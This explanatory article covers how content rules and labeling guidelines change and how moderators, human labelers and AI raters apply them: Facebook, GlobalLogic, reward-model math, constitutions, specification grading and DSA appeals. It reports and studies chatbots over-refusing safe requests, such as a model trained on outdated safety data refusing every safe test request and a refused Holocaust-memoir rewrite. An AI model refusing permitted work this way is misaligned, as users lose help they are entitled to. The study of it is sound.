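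Kettemann and Schulz call their study a snapshot and don't generalize from it. They couldn't establish when Facebook's leaders stepped in, and Facebook usually doesn't publish the names of the people it consults. In at least one case, the outside groups seemed unable to follow the details of the rule they were discussing. Still, a clear strength of the process was that Facebook considered training and software before a rule took effect.

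The steps end when the rule goes live, which is reasonable for a platform. A company that trains a reward model also needs to decide what to do with the labels made under the old rule.

### How changes reached Phoenix

Facebook made official changes to its rules every other Wednesday, but Newton found that moderators in Phoenix also received guidance on developing issues almost every day. Much of it appeared on Workplace, a version of Facebook for companies. Workplace sorted posts by engagement rather than date, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it.

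This caused the most trouble during breaking news. After events such as the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers would tell moderators to remove a video, then post a separate message a few hours later telling them to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever message they saw. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

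Diana, a former moderator, said these mistakes also lowered moderators' accuracy scores. Three errors in an audit of 50 decisions were enough to miss the target, so a moderator who followed the older message on three copies of the same video could miss it because of how Workplace sorted posts.

Some official changes were easy to miss too. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to consider whether someone who expressed hatred of a gender had just been through a break-up. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but the same words after "I just broke up with my boyfriend" no longer did. The right decision on that post depended on when a moderator saw it, so an auditor who checked it a week later had to know which rule had applied that day.

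Labelers have similar complaints. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. A company could avoid the Workplace problem with fairly little effort by showing the current rule on the labeling screen and marking every earlier instruction as withdrawn.

### What outsiders could see

Facebook published a fuller version of its standards in April 2018, but without a history of changes. Ed Summers complained about the missing history a few weeks later in a blog post, inkdroid's *Community Rules as Documents* (2018). The Internet Archive's copies were empty because the page loaded each section only when a reader clicked on it. Summers suspected that Facebook had built the page this way to make changes hard to track, though a web developer might choose the same design for ordinary reasons. He preferred the approach of GitHub, a site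 where programmers store and track code, which keeps its own policies there too so that anyone can see what changed and when.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now publishes a history of this kind. It lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech rules between May 25, 2018, less than three weeks after the conference, and February 29, 2024. The current page, *Hateful Conduct*, also shows earlier wording with the edits. Meta now gives some protection to traits such as occupation when a post mentions them together with a protected trait. That should cover the Indian taxi drivers whom users could freely attack in 2017.

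However, the history lists no version between August 31, 2018 and March 20, 2019, even though moderators received the break-up rule in January 2019. Either the public text already contained the exception, or moderators applied it for about two months before users could read it. The history also covers only the public text, and Meta usually keeps its moderators' more detailed rules secret, as The Independent pointed out in January 2025.

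A list of edits can also mislead. In January 2025, Meta deleted a line about comparing Black people to farm equipment from one part of the page and put it back in another. A reader who saw only the deletion would have thought Meta now allowed the comparison. Users also have to look for changes themselves, since Meta treats an update to the website as sufficient notice, according to its *Policies* page.

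Outside groups that keep their own records of rule changes provide a useful check. Schneide (2025) described the same rewrite in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to platforms' terms. He reported that Meta had removed every mention of "offline violence". The phrase appears once in the current text, so either Meta restored it or Schneide missed it, and comparing dated copies of the policy would show which.

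### The slur guidance at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic's raters had no public record to consult when their instructions on slurs changed. Rachael Sawyer, who had rated Google's AI products since March 2024, told Bansal that Gemini originally wasn't allowed to use racial slurs at all. In February 2025, she said, the rule changed to allow Gemini to repeat a slur the user had typed, but not to introduce one. The same applied to sexist remarks, stereotypes and pornographic material.

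In April, GlobalLogic sent its raters new guidelines, a copy of which Bansal has seen. Under these guidelines, an answer that repeated hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies was not a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't generated the material itself. Google told Bansal that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed.

Bansal suggested that the new guidance might be connected to Google's December 2024 update to its public policy. Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and didn't affect enforcement. It also announced new language allowing exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Both statements can be true only if Google had already been making such exceptions without writing them down.

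The connection to the raters' guidelines looks weak, though. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets rules for people who use Google's AI products and allows exceptions for purposes such as education or for a substantial public benefit. GlobalLogic's guidelines depended on who had typed the words first. Under the April guidelines, Gemini could repeat a slur that someone had pasted in to insult a neighbor, even though that person had no educational purpose.

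The April document is good evidence of what GlobalLogic told its raters, but it doesn't establish what the earlier rule was. For that we have Sawyer's account, which is plausible because she had been doing the work for almost a year. Neither shows who ordered the change or whether Gemini's answers to users changed as a result. Sawyer and Google may both be right. Google's denial covers only hate speech, while the document also covered harassment, pornography, violence and lies. A contractor can also receive new instructions for applying a policy that the company hasn't changed, much as Facebook could change its operational guidance without changing its public standards. Dated copies of the raters' guidelines would resolve most of this uncertainty.

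Suppose a user pastes in an angry message that contains a slur and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling. Answer A returns the corrected message with the slur still in it, and answer B refuses. In January 2025, a rater who followed the rule as Sawyer describes it would have chosen B. In May, a rater could choose A, because it no longer broke the rule and did what the user asked. Both raters would have applied the rule correctly. Google says raters' judgments don't directly affect its models, so these two labels may never have been used in training. If a company does train on such labels, its training data would contain a contradiction.

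### Labels that go out of date

OpenAI researchers Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human safety data "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve". Correcting the data may mean discarding labels or spending a long time collecting new ones. Developers may not notice the fault until they have finished training the chatbot.

One of their experiments included a chatbot trained on outdated safety data. The researchers measured how often each chatbot refused forbidden requests in the style their current policy required, with only a brief apology and a statement that it couldn't help. They did this after the chatbot had learned from example answers and again after training with a reward model.

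| Safety data | Ideal refusals after learning from examples | Ideal refusals after training with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outdated human data | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Current human data | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| Outdated human data, with automatic rule checks added to the reward | 6.7% | 75.2% |

On this measure, outdated data was no better than no safety data. The example answers were outdated too, so the old preference labels didn't cause the whole difference, but training with the reward model widened it. The 0 percent means that the chatbot didn't refuse forbidden requests in the current style, not that it helped with them. It also refused many safe requests, a fault known as over-refusal, which the automatic checks reduced. The 75.2 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same kind of checks to train that chatbot and to grade it.

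Old labels can do damage even when they are a tiny part of the dataset. In an early run of the same project, human safety labels were 1 percent of the reward model's data, but the finished chatbot refused every safe request in the test. For safe requests, the labels contained three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a safe request was wrong. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by adding a low-ranked refusal for each safe request. So a company can't ignore its outdated labels on slurs just because nearly all of its other labels are about cooking and code.

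Labels can also become outdated while the rule stays the same. *StalePO* (2026) deals with machine translation, where human editors correct a model's output and developers use the corrections as preferred answers. When a better model replaces the old one, the label remains true because the correction is still better than the original translation. But the new model's own translation may already be better than the editor's in most respects, in which case learning to imitate the editor's version would make the model worse. Companies should therefore record which model wrote the answers as well as which rule the labeler applied.

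People's own preferences change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained a separate model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of four settings, the model made more errors over time for some participants. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses a similar problem in live feedback, where people score an AI system's behavior as they watch it. It compares only scores given within a short time of each other and ignores differences smaller than 5 percent of the range.

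The same precaution makes sense for companies whose labelers grade answers separately. If one answer got a 3 in March and another got a 4 in June, the labeler may just have become more generous. A labeler who compares two answers side by side is equally generous to both, so this drift matters less. But comparing answers side by side does not help when the company changes its definition of the better answer.

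### What the reward model learns from both rules

Suppose a company has 10,000 labels on requests like the one to fix the spelling of a message with a slur. Labelers made 6,000 of them under an old rule that favored refusing, and preferred the refusal 90 percent of the time. They made the other 4,000 under a new rule that favored helping, and preferred the refusal only 10 percent of the time. Together, the refusal won

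0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

of the comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives the refusal a lead of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The old rule alone would have given it a lead of 2.2, and the new rule alone would have put it 2.2 behind.

Neither rule was meant to produce a reward model that scores the two responses almost equally. The refusal still scores slightly higher, so training pushes the chatbot toward the behavior the company has just abandoned. The gap is also so small that a difference in length or polish could reverse it, and whether the chatbot refuses a particular request might then depend on how well it phrases the alternative.

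This calculation assumes the reward model can't distinguish old labels from new ones. If the old prompts happened to be shorter, the model might instead learn to favor refusals for short requests and help for long ones, which would be just as wrong and harder to notice.

The mixture also looks like ordinary disagreement among labelers. Two labelers working under the same rule would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, but two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would agree only 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51 percent of the time. A manager who saw the second figure might retrain or replace the labelers, even though they had followed their instructions quite well. Calculating agreement separately for each version of the guideline would show that the drop came from mixing the versions.

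Collecting more labels under the new rule helps only slowly. The refusal's lead disappears once there are 6,000 new labels to match the 6,000 old ones. With 54,000 new labels, nine for every old one, the refusal is behind by about 1.5, still well short of 2.2.

### What to do with the old labels

A company can deal with the 6,000 old labels more directly. The table shows the refusal's lead in reward score after each remedy, assuming labelers who rejudge old pairs choose the refusal 10 percent of the time.

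| Remedy | Refusal's lead | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.32 | None at first |
| Count each old label as half a label | −0.23 | Half the weight of the old labels |
| Count each old label as a tenth of a label | −1.4 | Nine-tenths of their weight |
| Relabel the old pairs, but overlook one in five | −1.4 | 4,800 new judgments |
| Relabel all the old pairs | −2.2 | 6,000 new judgments |
| Discard all the old labels | −2.2 | 6,000 labels |

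**Stamping** each label with the version of the rule doesn't change any of these numbers, but without it the company can't reliably identify the old labels. A date is a poor substitute. Sawyer noticed the new treatment of slurs in February, but the document arrived in April, so nobody could tell from the date which rule a rater had applied in March. The stamp should record the version the rater had on screen. The company could also give the reward model the text of that version with each pair of answers. The model could then learn that the refusal is the better answer under one rule and the worse answer under the other, instead of averaging the two.

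**Discarding** the old labels is quick, and it works well if the company has plenty of new ones. When Mu and colleagues cut their current human safety data down to 518 answers, the share of ideal refusals dropped from 93.8 percent to 1.2 percent, hardly better than the share with the outdated data. Discarding everything collected before the change also wastes labels that the change doesn't affect. For example, a new rule about slurs has no bearing on labels that record which of two poems is better.

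**Relabeling** keeps the prompts and answers and replaces only the judgments. There is some evidence that this is worthwhile, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports better results after relabeling previously discarded data. The paper calls this observation purely empirical and doesn't test a change of rule. AI raters can make relabeling much cheaper.

It is hard to find every label that the change affects. A search for slurs would find the obvious cases, but GlobalLogic's April guidelines also covered repeated lies and harassment, which often contain no particular word to search for. The person who writes the new rule can best list the kinds of request it affects, and should do so before it takes effect. Labelers can then judge a random sample of pairs from outside the list under the new rule. If many of those judgments change, the list is too short. Relabeling isn't enough if the new rule favors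 a kind of answer that neither old model wrote, such as one that corrects the spelling and warns the user about the slur. The company then needs new answers as well.

**Weighting** labels by date is best suited to gradual change, such as the shifting preferences in *Moral Change or Noise?*, where there is no clear line between old and new. It works poorly when a company rewrites a rule. If the old labels get half weight, the reward model still scores the responses favored by the old and new rules almost equally. Cutting their weight to a tenth works better, but if the company does this to every old label in its dataset, it also loses most of what those labels taught the model about grammar, accuracy and everything else the new rule didn't change.

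**A fixed test set** can reveal unintended drift in labels, though it doesn't repair them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists labels that change over time among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. A company could mix the same 200 pairs into its labelers' work every month. Suppose the share of pairs in which they prefer the refusal falls from 90 to 80 percent between two months, although the guideline hasn't changed. Chance would typically change that share by about 3.5 points, so the labelers have probably become more permissive. With only 50 pairs, chance would typically change it by about 7 points, and the same fall would be weak evidence of drift.

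The test set is also useful after a deliberate rule change, because labelers should change their judgments only on the pairs that the new rule covers. If they also start to accept slurs that the chatbot introduced itself, they have read the rule too broadly, and the company can correct them before they produce thousands of labels.

Keeping a few questions the same can serve a similar purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Meta took through 15 versions. The questions for labelers changed as the chatbot gained abilities and showed new faults. But Meta always asked them whether an answer was a false refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase, so the company could compare those two judgments across versions.

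Labelers will eventually recognize pairs that they see every month, and the answers will start to look dated beside those of newer models. The company can replace 20 of the 200 pairs at a time and use the other 180 to compare each month's results with the previous month's.

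## Giving the rulebook to AI raters

An AI rater is a language model that reads the guideline and makes the judgment itself. It can redo thousands of old labels soon after a rule changes, and it needs no separate notice of which version applies. But it still has to interpret the rule, and its interpretation can depend on which model the company uses and even on where an exception appears in the text.

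### From a principle to a label

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known way to train a chatbot with an AI rater. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model that follows any instruction answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticizes each answer under one principle, drawn at random from a written list called the constitution, and the model revises its answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, developers train a new model on the revised answers.

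The second phase produces preference labels. The new model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI rater judges which one better fits a randomly drawn principle. One principle favors the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The random draw also settles conflicts between principles. Suppose ten principles bear on a pair of answers, and seven favor the cautious answer while three favor the helpful one. The cautious answer then wins about 70 percent of the draws. Adding two more versions of a cautious principle raises its share to 75 percent, so repeating a value gives it more weight. Claude's constitution has some of this repetition, with separate principles about overall threats, existential risks and long-term risks to humanity.

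In rubric grading, the AI rater grades one answer at a time against written criteria, and developers can use the grade directly as a reward. The automatic checks that Mu and colleagues added to OpenAI's safety training worked this way. A rubric can also describe the points on a scale. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly answers favored a given value. Models often score inconsistently when they simply supply a number, so the researchers had Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways to answer each question, from strongly opposing the value to strongly favoring it, and then match real answers to the descriptions. The descriptions give the rater something concrete to compare answers with, but a mistake in the rubric affects every answer it is used to grade.

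### How much work AI raters have taken over

Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline overstates the plan, which was for AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's summary of a Financial Times report, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). People still usually handle users' appeals, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

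Other platforms divide the work in a similar way. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write that people in moderation now mostly review edge cases and appeals, and increasingly label training data.

Meta and its employees disagree about the results. Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told The Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage from the Guardian article reporting that some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

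Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is an average. If 80 percent of the posts in its tests were in English, AI could make 25 percent fewer mistakes on those and 35 percent more on the rest, and the total would still fall by 13 percent. Meta would need to publish results by language to answer its employees.

It is less clear how much preference labeling AI does. Zhang and colleagues write that language models supply much of the training signal for constitutions and similar documents. Yet OpenAI had hundreds of contractors on Project Lily in September 2026, and its suppliers dismissed people who let AI do the work. OpenAI evidently still wants human judgments for some purposes, but this doesn't show what share of its labels comes from people.

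### Five models read one constitution

He et al. tested how consistently AI raters interpret a constitution. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They then showed five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families real exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and asked whether the answer in each exchange complied with a given rule.

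They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the models say yes, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, 94 percent of the time, on a rule that required an answer to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment.

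Most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a lasagna recipe, one model may pass the answer because it doesn't discriminate against anyone, while another fails it because it doesn't recognize any right. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies, and Constitutional AI has no step to check that. The problem is harder to see when the rater must choose between two recipes on grounds of equality, because its choice becomes a preference label like any other.

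The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they kept the rule and told all five models how to read it. They adapted 12 reading strategies from the principles judges use to interpret laws. For example, a "narrow" reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a "broad" one follows the rule's purpose. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules that had divided the models most.

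| Rule | No strategy | Best of the 12 | Worst of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best strategy reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but no single strategy was best for every rule. Treating a rule's list as complete worked best for equality and human control, and made no difference for caution. Picking the best strategy after seeing the results slightly overstates the improvement a company should expect on new conversations.

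The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, simulated 12 interpreters by reading each rule in all 12 ways. A smaller model learned to propose revisions. Its reward depended mostly on how well the 12 readings agreed, with a fifth of the weight on staying close to the original text. The researchers again chose the five rules with the most disagreement and tested the revisions on the same 5,000 conversations.

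| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
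| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72 to 95 percent. The first three revisions turn a duty into a ban, which probably explains much of their success. For example, a lasagna recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't condone it either, so every interpreter can pass it under a rule against condoning torture. The new rule is also weaker, because a neutral description of torture could break the original and satisfy the revision. Still, most of the seven people who compared the versions thought that each of the five revisions kept the original meaning.

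A simpler method asked a model for ten revisions at a time and kept the one that caused the least disagreement, with no penalty for changing the text. For four of the five rules, at most half of the reviewers thought the revision kept the original meaning. The method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Nobody wanted that rule, even though raters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song.

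Using one model in place of many is also risky, because it can make an ambiguous rule look clear. For the equality rule, entropy was only 0.03 across Qwen's different readings, the lowest of all 56 rules, but 0.81 across five different models, the highest of all.

### Grading answers against OpenAI's specification

Longer documents don't remove these disagreements. OpenAI's model specification describes in detail how its models should behave, and Zhang and colleagues looked for requests that it doesn't settle. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had models write more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two of them. In one, a user about to face the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. On more than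 70,000 of them, most of the models differed substantially in which value they favored.

The researchers then gave the full specification to three AI graders, which checked 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent as violations or unclear cases, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 percent. Pairs of graders agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers, and kappa across all three was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday requests should be higher.

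The graders' reasons are more useful than the totals. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang, and the chatbot declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the specification lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude called the refusal a violation because the specification lets users transform their own material. Both provisions are in the specification, so OpenAI would have to decide which one takes priority.

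Disagreement among the chatbots also signaled violations of the specification. The graders judged, by majority vote, that all five OpenAI models broke it on 9.7 percent of the requests where answers differed most, compared with 0.7 percent where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to contradictions and gaps in the document. That is plausible for the cases they read closely, but a difficult request can also make every model err when the rule is clear.

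Compliance checks have another limit for preference labeling: they don't rank the answers that pass. One user in a dangerous neighborhood asked how to build weapons for self-defense. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The graders passed all of them. That is enough for a moderator, but a labeler would probably clearly prefer the answers that offered alternatives. To train a reward model, a rubric must also describe what makes one permitted answer better than another.

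### When the wording changes the decision

Platforms can now give a moderation policy to a general-purpose model as part of its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a developer's written policy and returns a decision with an explanation. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, but an edit can also change decisions the developer didn't mean to affect.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Spotify on playlist requests that moderators had labeled. The researchers wrote the same policy in several styles and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Bullet points and sections worked best, and wordy descriptions worst. A concise version and one with altered punctuation were each right about 79 percent of the time, yet they led to different decisions on some requests. Overall accuracy can hide many such differences,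 since two versions that are each wrong on 21 percent of requests could lead to different decisions on as many as 42 percent.

Some of those differences might have appeared even with identical wording, because a model doesn't always repeat its decisions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) separated this inconsistency from the effect of wording. The raters read records of what AI agents had done and judged whether each agent had behaved safely under a written policy. The researchers first ran the same prompt three times. They then rephrased the policy or moved its exceptions, and three people confirmed that each rewrite kept the meaning. Finally, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

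| AI rater | Verdicts that differ on identical reruns | Extra changes after a rewrite with the same meaning | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that raters respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength", but their numbers don't support this. The lenient policy changed far more verdicts than the rewrites did, and all but one of those changes went in the right direction. Still, some harmless edits had a sizable effect. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts. For GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model in the test, rewording made no measurable difference. Its main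 weakness was giving different verdicts on identical prompts, which a company can reduce by running close cases several times and taking the majority verdict.

Irrelevant details in the policy can also change an AI rater's verdicts. When the researchers added version numbers and audit dates, 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. A company should therefore keep both out of the rater's prompt.

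Smaller models can be much more fragile. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" without changing the policy. On one set of cases, the share of harmless items that Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged fell from 26 to 4 percent, but the share of harmful items it missed rose from 6 to 46 percent.

A company that uses another developer's model as a rater has even less control. Neumann and colleagues explain that such models rank the developer's instructions above those of its customers, so the rater may apply rules that the company never wrote.

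One alternative is to give the system decided cases instead of a policy. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which they built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. A model summarizes each new post in a fixed format, and software finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past decisions. The software counts the decision on each post that is similar enough as a vote. If no post is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of changing the models.

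The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which changed category under a new policy. In the best results, 87 percent of the posts it put in a category belonged there, and it found 90 percent of the posts that belonged. Decisions no longer depend on how a policy is phrased, but a wrongly decided precedent counts toward the decision on every post that resembles it. Someone also has to find and relabel the right cases, as a company with outdated preference labels must.

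### Gains and risks

AI raters are most clearly useful before a rule takes effect. Facebook learned that its rules had odd results after thousands of moderators had applied them. A company with AI raters can test a draft rule on hundreds of cases in an afternoon and read the reason for every decision. AI raters can also replace outdated labels after a rule change, though people should still check a sample of the new labels.

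The main danger is that one AI rater may misread a rule and repeat the mistake in every label. When human raters misread a rule, some of them usually still choose the right answer.

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five raters are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 6 percent of cases. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 20 percent, as often as a single rater, even though all five agree. Real models fall in between. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy changed different verdicts for different models, so a panel should cancel out many of those errors, but not a preference for long answers that every model has.

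A rater's written reasons may also omit what caused its verdict. If a rater changes its verdict because an exception has moved, its explanation will probably discuss the agent's behavior and never mention the move. A company can test an explanation by changing the feature it cites. In Zhang and colleagues' study, o3 flagged an answer about how banks assess loans and gave the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice as the reason. If someone added the disclaimer and o3 still flagged the answer, the missing disclaimer would have been at most part of the reason.

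Palla and colleagues worry that companies will start to favor rules that models find easy to apply, even when those rules serve the policy less well. Facebook did something similar for its moderators when it replaced "ugly" with features anyone could check. The rule about songs shows how far automatic rewriting can go in this direction if nobody compares the result with the original purpose.

### Testing a draft rule

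A trial can catch many of these problems before a rule produces any labels. Under the earlier health rule, for example, labelers should prefer the answer that recommends a doctor if the user reports a symptom, and otherwise the one that answers the question directly.

The company first collects 100 hard pairs of answers. Some come from escalated cases and some are pairs that labelers disagreed on. The rule's author adds others that test the rule's limits, including the chest pain on the stairs, the tiredness after the clocks change and the friend who took twenty paracetamol tablets.

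Two doctors and the author then set the gold labels, before they see any AI judgments. They should ask which answer best serves the rule's purpose of getting people in danger to a doctor in time. If they just follow the wording, the trial can't show that the wording is wrong. For a rule about what the public finds offensive, Coyne's argument against gold labels applies, and the company should instead compare the raters with the percentages from a representative group.

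Four AI raters from different developers judge every pair. Each sees the answers in both orders, three times under the draft and three times under a rewording with the same meaning. That makes 4,800 judgments, which the company can sort by what went wrong:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree and match the gold label | The rule works for this case | Keep it as an example |
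| Raters agree but contradict the gold label | The wording requires something its author didn't intend | Rewrite the rule |
| Raters disagree with one another | A term has more than one reasonable meaning | Define it or add an example |
| One rater keeps changing its answer | The rater is unreliable, or the answers are very close | Replace the rater or give such cases to people |
| The doctors and the author disagree | The company hasn't decided what it wants | Decide before rewriting |

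The paracetamol case would probably fall in the second row. All four raters could follow the rule and choose the dangerous answer, and only the gold label would reveal the mistake.

The company should set its thresholds for rewriting the rule before it sees the results. It might rewrite the rule if most raters contradict the gold label on more than 5 of the 100 pairs, if they do so on even one pair where the wrong answer could kill someone, or if the raters split on more than 10 pairs. The right numbers depend on the subject, because more errors are acceptable for a rule about tone than for one about overdoses.

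A revised rule then needs to be tested on new cases, because its author has seen the first 100 and may have written exceptions that fit only those. The company could use 300 new pairs with their own gold labels, and include ordinary health questions to check that the rule doesn't favor telling everyone to see a doctor. If the raters match the gold label on all 300, the true error rate on similar questions is probably below 1 percent. If they fail and the author revises the rule again, the next test needs new pairs too. When people will also apply the rule, a few labelers should judge the same pairs, since they may misunderstand different words than the AI raters do.

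The company should rerun the trial whenever it replaces an AI rater or changes the prompt's layout. A new model can apply an old rule differently, which causes version drift even though nobody has edited the guideline. The company should therefore record the model and exact prompt used to produce each label.

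## Hearing appeals against labels and rules

People contest moderation for three main reasons. A moderator may think an auditor wrongly marked a decision as an error, a user may think a platform wrongly removed a post, and anyone may think a rule is wrong. Platforms have a separate procedure for each kind of complaint. Preference labeling also has audited workers and disputed rules, but users can't ask a company to reverse a label, so AI companies can copy only some of these procedures.

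### Getting the point back

At Facebook's site in Phoenix, moderators lost accuracy points when an auditor marked a decision wrong, but they could appeal to the auditor. Newton reports that moderators called a successful appeal "getting the point back".

Moderators had good reason to contest every error, since winning one appeal could lift their score back above the target their jobs depended on. At the site's average score, auditors marked roughly 4,000 decisions wrong each week.

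Cognizant made appeals harder by requiring moderators to get a subject matter expert's approval first. Moderators who had lost too many points could ask Facebook for a final decision, but Newton's sources said Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook got through its backlog. A company can avoid this by suspending the penalty until it has heard the appeal.

Moderators also knew which auditor had marked them down. Cognizant prohibited them from lobbying auditors, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One of the two, Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a mark, and he began to bring a gun to work. If a second auditor had heard each appeal without knowing who the moderator or the first auditor was, moderators would have had little reason to confront Randy.

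Appeals also correct auditors' mistakes in only one direction. Moderators don't appeal when an auditor overlooks an error, as in Miguel's example of the heroin sale. Every successful appeal raises the score, so a site that grants more appeals looks more accurate even if its moderators make the same decisions.

Labelers need a way to object too. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings were a poor substitute because they favored the more forceful rater. OpenAI's contractors can hardly contest a suspicion that they used AI if reviewers won't tell them what raised it.

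Objections are especially useful when they concern a gold label. Suppose labelers normally match correct gold labels 90 percent of the time, but 10 of the first 20 to see a pair choose the other answer. If the gold label were right and the labelers judged independently, the chance of 10 or more misses would be less than one in 100,000. The company should stop using that gold label until its author has reviewed it. If the label is wrong, everyone who lost a point should get it back, including those who never complained.

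### What European users can do

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to contest a platform's decision. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's post or account to explain why and tell them how to object. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified under the Act. Users can also go to court.

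Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified dispute settlement bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026). Platforms pay for the procedure, and users generally pay nothing. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform left the post up. The bodies' decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith.

Users complain to platforms in enormous numbers. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they had appealed 165 million decisions internally by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025:

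| Step | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside dispute settlement | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The first row leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which didn't report the results. Users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints in the table.

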